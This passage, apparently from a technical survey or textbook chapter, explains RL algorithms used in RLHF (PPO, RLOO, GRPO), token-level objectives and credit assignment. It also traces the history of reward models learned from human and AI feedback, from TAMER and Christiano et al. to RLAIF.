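Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and others published in 2017, was the standard algorithm in early RLHF. It trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the final reward $R$ from the prompt and the tokens so far. If $V_t$ is the critic's prediction just before token $t$, the simplest advantage for that token is $R - V_t$, so the baseline changes from token to token.

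PPO can also rely on the critic more heavily. Suppose that the reward comes only at the end, and let $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$ be the change in the prediction when token $t$ appears. For the last token, the actual reward takes the place of the next prediction. The advantage is then

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the changes add up to $R - V_t$, and the critic is only a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is just the change in the prediction.

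If a three-token completion ends with a reward of 0 and the critic predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 before the successive tokens, the advantages with $\lambda = 1$ are −0.5, −0.6 and −0.2. With $\lambda = 0$ they are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, so the second token gets most of the blame and the first gets some credit. Setting $\lambda = 0$ reduces noise because randomness in later tokens no longer affects the advantage of earlier ones. But it also makes the gradient wrong on average if the critic's predictions are wrong, and more samples will not correct that.

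PPO's other component limits the step. Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch of completions, although after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. For each token, the program computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

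The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Before the first update every ratio is 1, so the gradient of this expression is the ordinary policy gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with an original probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage adds nothing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. The probability can still move past these limits, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

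PPO needs a lot of memory. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four networks loaded at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model, used to penalize the policy for drifting from it.

### RLOO and GRPO: a baseline from other samples

A program can avoid training a critic by sampling several completions for the same prompt and comparing them. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses as the baseline for each completion the average reward of the others. For $k$ completions with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$,

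$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Kool and colleagues proposed the estimator in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019). The baseline for each completion excludes that completion's own reward, so the gradient estimate remains correct on average.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar R$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_R$:

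$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose the program draws A, A, B and C from the example policy. Their rewards have an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.09.

| Completion | Reward | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| A | 1 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| B | 0 | −1.67 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
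| C | 3 | +2.33 | +1.75 | +1.61 |

Including the completion's own reward in the group mean does little harm, although it seems to break the rule about baselines. It multiplies the RLOO advantages by $1 - 1/k$, which is three quarters in the fourth column. The gradient is therefore somewhat too short, but on average it points in the same direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Making all four rewards a hundred times smaller would not change the GRPO advantages, so a prompt whose completions are nearly equally good moves the policy as much as one whose completions differ greatly. Wei and colleagues warn that this can give too much weight to uninformative groups when rewards are continuous, as a reward model's are. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. In both versions, a group whose rewards are all equal has no effect.

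| | Baseline | Advantages within a completion | Limit on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | Critic's prediction from the text so far | Differ from token to token | Clipped probability ratio |
| **RLOO** | Mean reward of the other completions | The same for every token | No clipping; one update on fresh samples |
| **GRPO** | Group mean, then division by standard deviation | The same for every token | Clipped probability ratio |

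### Whether a critic is worth training

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that RLHF does not need PPO's low-variance estimates and limits on each update, because these suit policies that start from random parameters, whereas a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. They tested this on summarising Reddit posts and answering users in dialogue, using learned reward models and the open models Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion).

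They first took PPO apart. The reward it reached fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, so relying more on the critic made matters worse. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the result. They then compared complete methods by asking GPT-4 how often it preferred the trained model's text to a reference text. The table gives these win rates in percent:

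| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Critic as baseline only, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beats PPO partly because it uses more samples per prompt. REINFORCE with a running average does not use extra samples, and it still beat PPO in every column. The 23-point gap on Llama probably exaggerates the difference, though. The PPO-trained Llama's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 to 61 for the REINFORCE and RLOO models, which suggests that this PPO run went wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's preferences against human preferences.

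According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the usual recipe for training reasoning models had by 2026 replaced PPO's critic with a baseline computed from several responses to the same prompt. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the better option depends on the batch size.

When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on math problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 or 16 completions. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO equalled or beat every version of PPO. In a second test, a model learned to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer over as many as 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU hours instead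 of 342, but at the largest batch size GRPO needed 18 to 29% less computation for the same score.

Their cosine formula explains the pattern. A critic lowers the noise scale $\nu$, which matters most in a small batch, but it can also lower $c$, which a larger batch cannot correct. GRPO tended to overtake the versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's later predictions, which is consistent with what Ahmadian and colleagues saw when they lowered $\lambda$.

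The results probably overstate how well critics would work in RLHF. The critics for the math problems had access to the reference answer and a solution, and those for the computer tasks had access to the tests that would grade the work, but a critic that predicts human approval has no such information. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) suggests that critics are also hard to train because they must learn from one final reward per completion while the policy keeps changing, and that inaccurate or outdated predictions add noise to the advantages. *EVPO* (2026) tests whether a critic is helping by checking whether the rewards vary less after its predictions are subtracted. If they vary more, the critic is doing harm.

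The simpler estimators seem sufficient for the short, single-turn answers typical of early RLHF, as long as the program can sample enough answers. A critic is easier to justify when each completion is long and takes a lot of compute to generate.

### When a token-level objective is valid

The reward belongs to the whole completion, but PPO and GRPO apply their probability ratios token by token. If the policy that wrote the completions is exactly the one the program updates, this makes no difference: every ratio is 1, and the gradient for the completion is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. Once the two policies differ, the exact correction for a completion is a product. Writing $\mu$ for the policy that did the sampling,

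$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, explain in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* why this product of token probability ratios is hardly usable in practice. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the product is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004. One completion could dominate a batch while others contribute almost nothing.

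The usual token-level objective replaces the product with a sum. Let the ratio for token $t$ be $1 + \delta_t$. When the $\delta_t$ are small, products such as $\delta_1 \delta_2$ are negligible, and

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

The gradient of the right-hand side, multiplied by the reward, is REINFORCE with a separate ratio on each token's term. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the objective for whole completions, valid only while the two policies remain close. If a completion has 1,000 tokens and every ratio is 1.0001, the product of the ratios is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If every ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Real deviations partly cancel, but the ratios still need to stay closer to 1 in longer completions for the approximation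 to hold.

The policies differ for two reasons. The first is staleness, which builds up when the program makes several updates from the same batch. The second is that programs usually generate text and compute gradients with different software, and the two pieces of software give slightly different probabilities for identical parameters. This mismatch is worse for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are used.

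Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 4,096 math problems and a reward of 1 or 0. When they made only one update per batch, REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and the token ratios was the most stable method and scored highest. In this setting the ratios corrected only the numerical mismatch, but training soon collapsed without them. Dividing each completion's gradient by its length, as the original GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores. This division makes a token in a 100-token answer count ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage.

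In one set of experiments, training collapsed early when each large batch was split into two or four parts and the model was updated on each in turn, unless the training used both clipping and Routing Replay, which forces the model to reuse the subnetworks selected before the updates. Ahmadian and colleagues could omit clipping because their policy changed little between sampling and updating, but a program that makes more updates on each batch of samples probably needs it.

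### Credit for single tokens

Despite its name, a token-level objective does not identify which tokens contributed to the reward. RLOO and GRPO, like plain REINFORCE, separate useful tokens from irrelevant ones only statistically, which takes many samples.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of research on credit assignment, puts a typical RLHF answer at around 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on a set of competition math problems, and in one test of software-writing agents a single attempt took about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. If such an attempt fails and every token gets the same reward, one wrong command early on is penalized no more than the dozens of sensible ones after it.

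The most direct way to evaluate a token is to stop just before it and let the policy finish the text several times. The average reward of those continuations estimates what the critic tries to predict. VinePPO, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, does this and outperformed its PPO baselines on two collections of math problems. But eight continuations at every token of a 500-token answer would require generating 4,000 extra texts. Other methods therefore evaluate whole reasoning steps or extract the information from an existing network. RED, from 2024, fits a small regression to the reward model's internal states to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

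Li and colleagues keep the group of samples but calculate a separate baseline at each token position. Each baseline is an average of the group's rewards, with more weight on completions if the policy was unsure about their tokens up to that position. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with this method, 25.3% with GRPO and 24.4% with RLOO. Groups of 4 completions did about as well as groups of 32. The method only reduces noise and does not identify useful tokens. It also includes a completion's own reward in its baseline. With a group mean, this only shortens the gradient, but here the weight on that reward varies, so the error does more than shorten it. The error is largest in small groups.

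Some methods also multiply each token's gradient by a weight, such as one that is larger for improbable tokens. Unlike a baseline, these weights generally change the average gradient, so they help only if they emphasize the right tokens. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, points out that the weights may carry little information under LoRA, a popular way to save resources by freezing the model and training only small added matrices. The weights then mostly reflect the frozen model's uncertainty, become nearly uniform, or concentrate on a few arbitrary positions. Some reports that token weighting does not help may therefore reflect the use of LoRA rather than a flaw in token weighting. He proposes weighting tokens by how much the added matrices change the model's internal state, but claims only that this was competitive with other weightings in a small test on one 1.7-billion-parameter model.

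For agents that act on other software, recorded text may not determine the credit. Zhang proves this with a construction that can be pictured as an agent choosing between two commands while a server is in one of two hidden states. In every record, the command happens to match the state and the task succeeds. Command 1 might always work while command 0 works only in its matching state, or the reverse might be true. The records would be identical, but command 1 deserves positive credit in the first case and negative credit in the second. Only restoring the server's state and trying the other command would show which case holds. An ordinary written answer has no hidden server, and a program can generate new continuations from any point in it, so the obstacle in RLHF is chiefly the computation needed to generate and score them.

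## Why people cannot score every completion, and what predicting their judgement saves

Even a stable gradient estimate requires a score for every completion the policy samples. A program that checks answers can produce those scores with very little compute, but a person has to read each completion before scoring it.

### The cost of one training run

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Each training run used 2 million completions, and each completion needed a score.

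Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people took 3 to 5 seconds to choose between two short video clips. Judging text takes longer. The articles in the summarisation task ran to as many as 500 tokens, or very roughly 375 words, so a minute per judgement is a more realistic guess. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

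The table applies these figures to one run in which people score every completion, and to the labels Ziegler and colleagues used to train their reward models.

| | Judgements | Hours at 4 seconds each | Hours at 1 minute each | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People score every completion | 2,000,000 | 2,222 | 33,333 | $2,000,000 |
| Reward model for summaries | 60,000 | 67 | 1,000 | $60,000 |
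| Reward model for style | 5,000 | 6 | 83 | $5,000 |

At a minute per judgement, scoring every completion would take one person about 17 working years. The reward model reduced the number of judgements by a factor of 33 for summaries and 400 for style. The reduction in human work was somewhat smaller, because each label required a person to read four completions and choose the best, and because Ziegler and colleagues did not count the discarded work of unreliable labellers in their totals.

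In another respect, the table understates the saving, because developers rarely train a model only once. If they repeat the run with a different learning rate, the policy generates 2 million new completions, and people would have to score all of them. A reward model can score them without further labels, at least as long as they resemble the completions it was trained on.

Scoring by people would delay training even if money were no constraint. The summarisation runs updated the policy after every 512 completions, so a run had about 3,900 rounds, and each round could begin only after the previous round's completions had been scored. Fifty people taking a minute per judgement would need 10 minutes for each round and 28 days of round-the-clock work for the whole run. Generating later batches in advance would not help much, because they would come from an outdated policy.

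Human labelling can still delay training with a reward model if the model needs new labels during the run. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests queued with the labelling company and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Quality also suffered, because the reward model might already have trained on an unreliable worker's answers by the time the company identified that worker.

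### TAMER: predicting a trainer's approval

Researchers trained programs to predict human feedback before they applied the idea to language models. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches a program play a game and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict those signals and then chooses the actions for which it predicts the most approval.

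For Tetris, an action was the final placement of a falling piece. Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* reproduces the trainers' instructions. While one piece was falling, trainers could judge the placement of the previous one by pressing "p" for positive or "n" for negative, several times for emphasis if they wished.

The program described each placement by a list of numbers $f$, which measured how the placement changed the board. Its prediction of the trainer's signal was a weighted sum of these numbers, $\hat H = w \cdot f$. When the trainer sent a signal $h$, the program corrected the weights in proportion to its error:

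$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\, f$$

If the trainer pressed nothing, the program did not change the weights, since the trainer might have looked away or might already be satisfied. It chose each move by computing $\hat H$ for every possible placement and taking the one with the highest value. It did not need random moves to explore, because a trainer who disliked a move could keep pressing "n" until its predicted approval fell below that of another move, which the program would then try.

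Nine people trained Tetris programs. After two practice runs, their programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game of the third run. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
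| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Human feedback made learning much faster, but three of the four other methods eventually reached far higher peak performance. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further. The trained program could keep playing without them, and a reward model saves labour in the same way.

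In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The program acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge single actions. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that a key press referred to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit among the actions in that window. If a press came just as a new action began, the latest completed action would get no credit, the one before it 25%, and the two before that 37.5% each.

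Nineteen people trained the car. On average, their programs did better over the first five attempts than a standard algorithm tuned for performance over 20 attempts. The algorithm then caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

### Why TAMER looks only one step ahead

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of present and future rewards, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Converting a standard algorithm to TAMER involves setting $\gamma$ to 0, which leaves only the first term. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already thought about the future. For example, when a Tetris piece leaves an awkward gap, a good trainer disapproves as soon as the piece lands, even if the gap causes no trouble until twenty pieces later.

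This makes learning simple, but the trainer must know which actions lead to good results. Later methods ask people to judge the results and use reinforcement learning to find the actions that produce good ones. For example, a person can recognise a good backflip without knowing how the robot should move each joint to do one.

Judging a language model in TAMER's way would mean rating each token by the text it might lead to. RLHF instead asks people to judge finished completions. TAMER can choose where to put a Tetris piece by evaluating every placement, because there are at most a few dozen, but no program can evaluate $10^{80}$ sentences. The nearest practical equivalent is to keep the best of a few samples, while training a policy makes good completions more likely to be sampled.

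### Learning from comparisons of video clips

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to much harder tasks, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward predictor. Three processes ran at the same time:

- The policy acted in a simulator, and a policy-gradient algorithm updated it to raise the sum of the predicted rewards.
- A person received pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long. The person chose the better clip, declared a tie, or answered that the two were not comparable, in which case the program discarded the pair.
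- The reward predictor trained on the comparisons and passed its new parameters to the first process.

The policy trained on the latest predictions while people were still watching clips, so no process had to stop for the others. This removed the delay that direct scoring would cause, but it meant that the reward changed as the predictor learned. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods partly because they had already worked with changing rewards.

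To get more useful labels, the program also trained three predictors on different random samples of the labels, considered ten times as many pairs as it would show, and selected those on which their predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Eight years later, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still called collecting preferences "a critical bottleneck".

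#### Simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues measured success on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the policy. They also removed clues to the reward, such as an episode ending when a robot fell over. The people who made the comparisons were mostly contractors with a short description of each task.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward, although the results were less stable. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as simulated labels, which always went to the clip with the higher true reward.

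With 1,400 simulated labels, the learned reward did slightly better on average than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high true reward, which made learning easier. In the task with the four-legged Ant robot, labels from real people worked considerably better than simulated ones, apparently because the people had been instructed to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

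#### Atari games

Seven Atari games were a more difficult test. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, while the program hid the score on the screen. In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The outcome depended heavily on the game:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated labels matched or nearly matched the true reward |
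| Seaquest | Simulated labels eventually came near the true reward, but learning was slower |
| Qbert | The same with simulated labels; with human labels, the policy never passed the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated labels brought large improvements but never matched the true reward |
| Enduro | Human labels beat training on the true reward with the same algorithm |

Short clips of Qbert can be confusing, which may explain the failure in that game. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores. The labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from much earlier.

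A run lasted 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play at normal speed. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which made up about 0.55% of the run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took 5 hours of work, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Watching the whole run once would have cost about $6,700 at the same wage. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would bring little benefit, because labelling now cost about as much as computing.

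#### Behaviour without a reward function

The method is most useful where nobody has written a reward function. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback themselves and taught a one-legged simulated robot to perform a series of backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300, though changes in the background disrupted this. They did not measure success numerically in these demonstrations.

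#### What the method depended on

Christiano and colleagues also used simulated labels to test the method with parts removed and see which mattered. One failure came when they collected labels only at the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not shown, and the predictor had learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to long rallies repeating the same moves. So although predicting people's judgement saves labels, people may still need to provide some new ones as the policy changes.

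Showing people single frames instead of clips would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips the time they took rose roughly in line with the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clips for which time rose in this way.

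"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. On the robot tasks, a predictor trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on exact rewards, probably because those rewards varied widely in size. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

### Training directly on human scores

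A reward model can be wrong, so some researchers have tried to train directly on people's ratings. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) tested this on translation. The system translated each sentence once, received a rating for the translation, and updated immediately. It used a critic to reduce noise, but no model supplied missing ratings.

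Nguyen and colleagues simulated the ratings by distorting BLEU scores to imitate people. To make the noise realistic, they used 7,200 translations that several people had rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80 from a single person.

One pass through the data required about 167,000 ratings for German-to-English and 165,000 for Chinese-to-English. With exact BLEU scores as ratings, one pass raised the average BLEU of the sampled translations by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese, and BLEU on unseen text by 1.82 and 0.86. Five passes raised the average for sampled translations by 6.73 and 4.56 points, but required more than 800,000 ratings for each language. Each batch of 64 translations took 41 seconds to process, so one pass took almost 30 hours, not counting the time people would need to read the translations.

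The distortions did surprisingly little damage:

- **Coarse ratings.** A scale with six levels worked as well as a continuous one. Even with only two levels, the system improved by at least a point.
- **Random noise.** Noise as large as in the human data reduced the gain by about 30%.
- **Harsh or generous raters.** The system kept at least 90% of its gain in most cases. Extremely harsh ratings cut the gain for Chinese by 35%.

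Random errors in the ratings leave the gradient estimate correct on average, so more ratings can compensate for them. But these simulated raters were more reliable than real ones in one way, because BLEU always compared the output with a correct translation. A real person might overlook the same mistranslation every time, and more ratings from that person would not reveal it.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that ratings can be free. Facebook asked its users to rate translations from one to five stars. A company with many users might collect hundreds of thousands of ratings this way, but it could not make people respond before the model's next update. Few tasks attract so many volunteers.

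### Policy gradients from preferences alone

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate the gradient from people's comparisons without learning a reward model. They change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and ask people whether the changed policy behaves better. One update works as follows:

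1. Choose a random direction $v$ of length 1 and create a second policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small number.
2. Generate $N$ pairs of attempts at the task, one attempt from each policy.
3. Show every pair to $M$ people and record what share of them prefer the changed policy's attempt.
4. Convert each share into an estimated difference in reward, $\Delta_n$, by assuming a known relation between the two. Under the usual assumption, 73% of the votes correspond to a difference of about 1.
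5. Estimate the gradient for the $d$ parameters as

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta_n \right) v$$

and move the parameters along it.

The update moves the policy towards the changed version if people prefer it, and away from it if they prefer the original. The method is called "zeroth-order" because it uses only values, not derivatives.

The method needs many people per pair because a single vote gives a share of 0% or 100%, which provides almost no information about the size of the difference. It needs many updates because each one measures the slope in only one direction out of $d$. REINFORCE avoids this second problem by differentiating the policy's probabilities, so each completion gives an estimate of the slope for every parameter.

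Zhang and Ying prove an upper limit on the number of human judgements needed to bring the squared length of the gradient down to $\epsilon$. The limit is of the order of

$$\frac{d^8 H^3}{\epsilon^5} \log\frac{d}{\epsilon}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this limit by more than 256. The method may need far fewer judgements in practice, but the formula offers little reassurance for a policy with billions of parameters.

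The experiment used a grid of 25 squares with random rewards, on which a policy took 20 steps. To imitate wind or turbulence, each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. Every update used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million judgements. At 4 seconds per judgement, real people would need about 1,100 hours for a single update.

With the same number of judgements, the zeroth-order method reached an average return of 1.94, against 1.80 for a reward model with PPO. The margin of error was 0.09 for each, so the difference is small. The gap was wider, 2.13 against 1.72, when the simulated judges followed a preference formula that the zeroth-order method used but the reward model did not. The zeroth-order method still reached 2.02 with 100 judges per pair, or 100,000 judgements per update. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of queries may limit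 the method's practical use.

The number of judgements differs greatly between the approaches:

| | What people judged | Number of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari, with a reward model | Pairs of clips | 5,500 per run |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries, with a reward model | Sets of four summaries | 60,000 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, direct ratings (simulated) | Single translations | about 165,000 per pass |
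| Zhang and Ying, direct preferences (simulated) | Pairs of attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 per update |

The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the main reason for the gap is clear. Without a reward model, the program uses each judgement for one update and has little use for it afterwards. A reward model keeps learning from the same judgement and applies what it learns to completions no person has seen.

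### AI models as labellers and judges

Once language models could follow instructions, researchers began using them in place of human labellers. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a term Lambert traces to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI. According to Lambert, a preference label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01, and one from a person costs at least a hundred times as much.

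In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared preference labels from people with labels from a language model, on summaries and dialogue. For each pair of completions, they gave Google's PaLM 2 the prompt and both completions and asked which was better. They took the label from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", so it could be 60% to 40% instead of a plain choice. The order of the completions sometimes affected the answer, especially with smaller models, so they asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results.

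They also tested whether the AI's preferences matched people's. The match consistently improved when they asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering, while detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks. For summaries, they measured agreement only on pairs where the human labeller was very confident, which probably makes the AI look more accurate than it would on typical pairs.

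People disagree with each other, so a model that predicts their judgement can't sensibly be expected to agree with them perfectly. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, two of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Hired labellers agreed with each other less than 50% of the time.

A more useful test is whether people like the policy that results. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, trained a policy against each with a version of REINFORCE, and asked people to compare the policies' answers. They also tested a direct method, in which a language model grades every completion during training and no separate reward model exists. The table shows how often people preferred the first policy in each comparison:

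| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI grades against the starting model | 74% | 66% |

The differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant. In a third task, conversations about harmful topics, people rated 88% of the answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either. Training on both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone. The trained policies tended to write longer answers than the starting model, which can sway human evaluators, but they still did better after a correction for length.

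In the direct method, the judge assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 10, and the program takes the average weighted by those probabilities. If the judge splits its probability equally between 7 and 8, the grade is 7.5, which the program then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. Direct grading avoids a problem that Christiano and colleagues met in Pong. A reward model trained on the starting policy's completions becomes outdated as the policy changes, but a general-purpose judge isn't trained on those completions. For summaries, people preferred the directly graded policy 60% of the time over a policy trained with a reward model, where a judge of the same size had supplied the reward model's labels.

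For the 2019 run, 2 million AI judgements at less than $0.01 each would cost under $20,000, less than a third of the price of 60,000 human labels at $1 each. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to train a separate reward model than it was in 2019, though long completions or a judge that reasons before it answers would raise the price. A small reward model may also be faster than an AI judge.

An AI judge predicts human judgement, and its errors differ from those of people. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and noise averages out over many labels. If an AI judge consistently favours an irrelevant feature, such as confident wording, averaging does not help, and training will make that feature more common. Developers can counter position bias by reversing the order of the candidates because they know about that bias in advance, but they need people to check the results for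 biases that nobody suspects. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

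## How a reward model is fitted to human judgements

A reward model learns from a dataset of human judgements. To collect them, developers can ask people to rate each completion on a fixed scale or to choose the better of two completions. Most RLHF projects collect comparisons on the grounds that people make them more reliably than ratings, but the evidence for this is mixed.

### Ratings or comparisons

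Yang illustrates the case for comparisons with a third summary of the earthquake report, which wrongly mentions massive damage. One person might give it 4.1 and another 6.6, and the first might give it 3.2 a week later. Nearly everyone would presumably rank it below the accurate summary if they saw the two side by side.

Ratings contain more information than comparisons in principle, but they can also be noisier. A rating on a 100-point scale can take 100 values while a comparison has two outcomes, and sorting ratings turns them into comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments on a variety of tasks that single ratings were often much noisier than single comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows mathematically, for one common model of noise, that the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on how many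 items or judgements there are. Choosing between them therefore requires measuring the noise.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, did so for translation. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations into English. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the two translations in each pair. A quarter of the items appeared twice, to show whether people agreed with themselves. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

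| | Between people | Same person, second time |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| 5-point ratings, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Comparisons | 0.239 | 0.509 |

Standardising a person's ratings means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which corrects for harsh and generous raters. Comparisons have no equivalent correction. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing and found the task slightly easier, but with so few raters the difference in consistency was not statistically significant.

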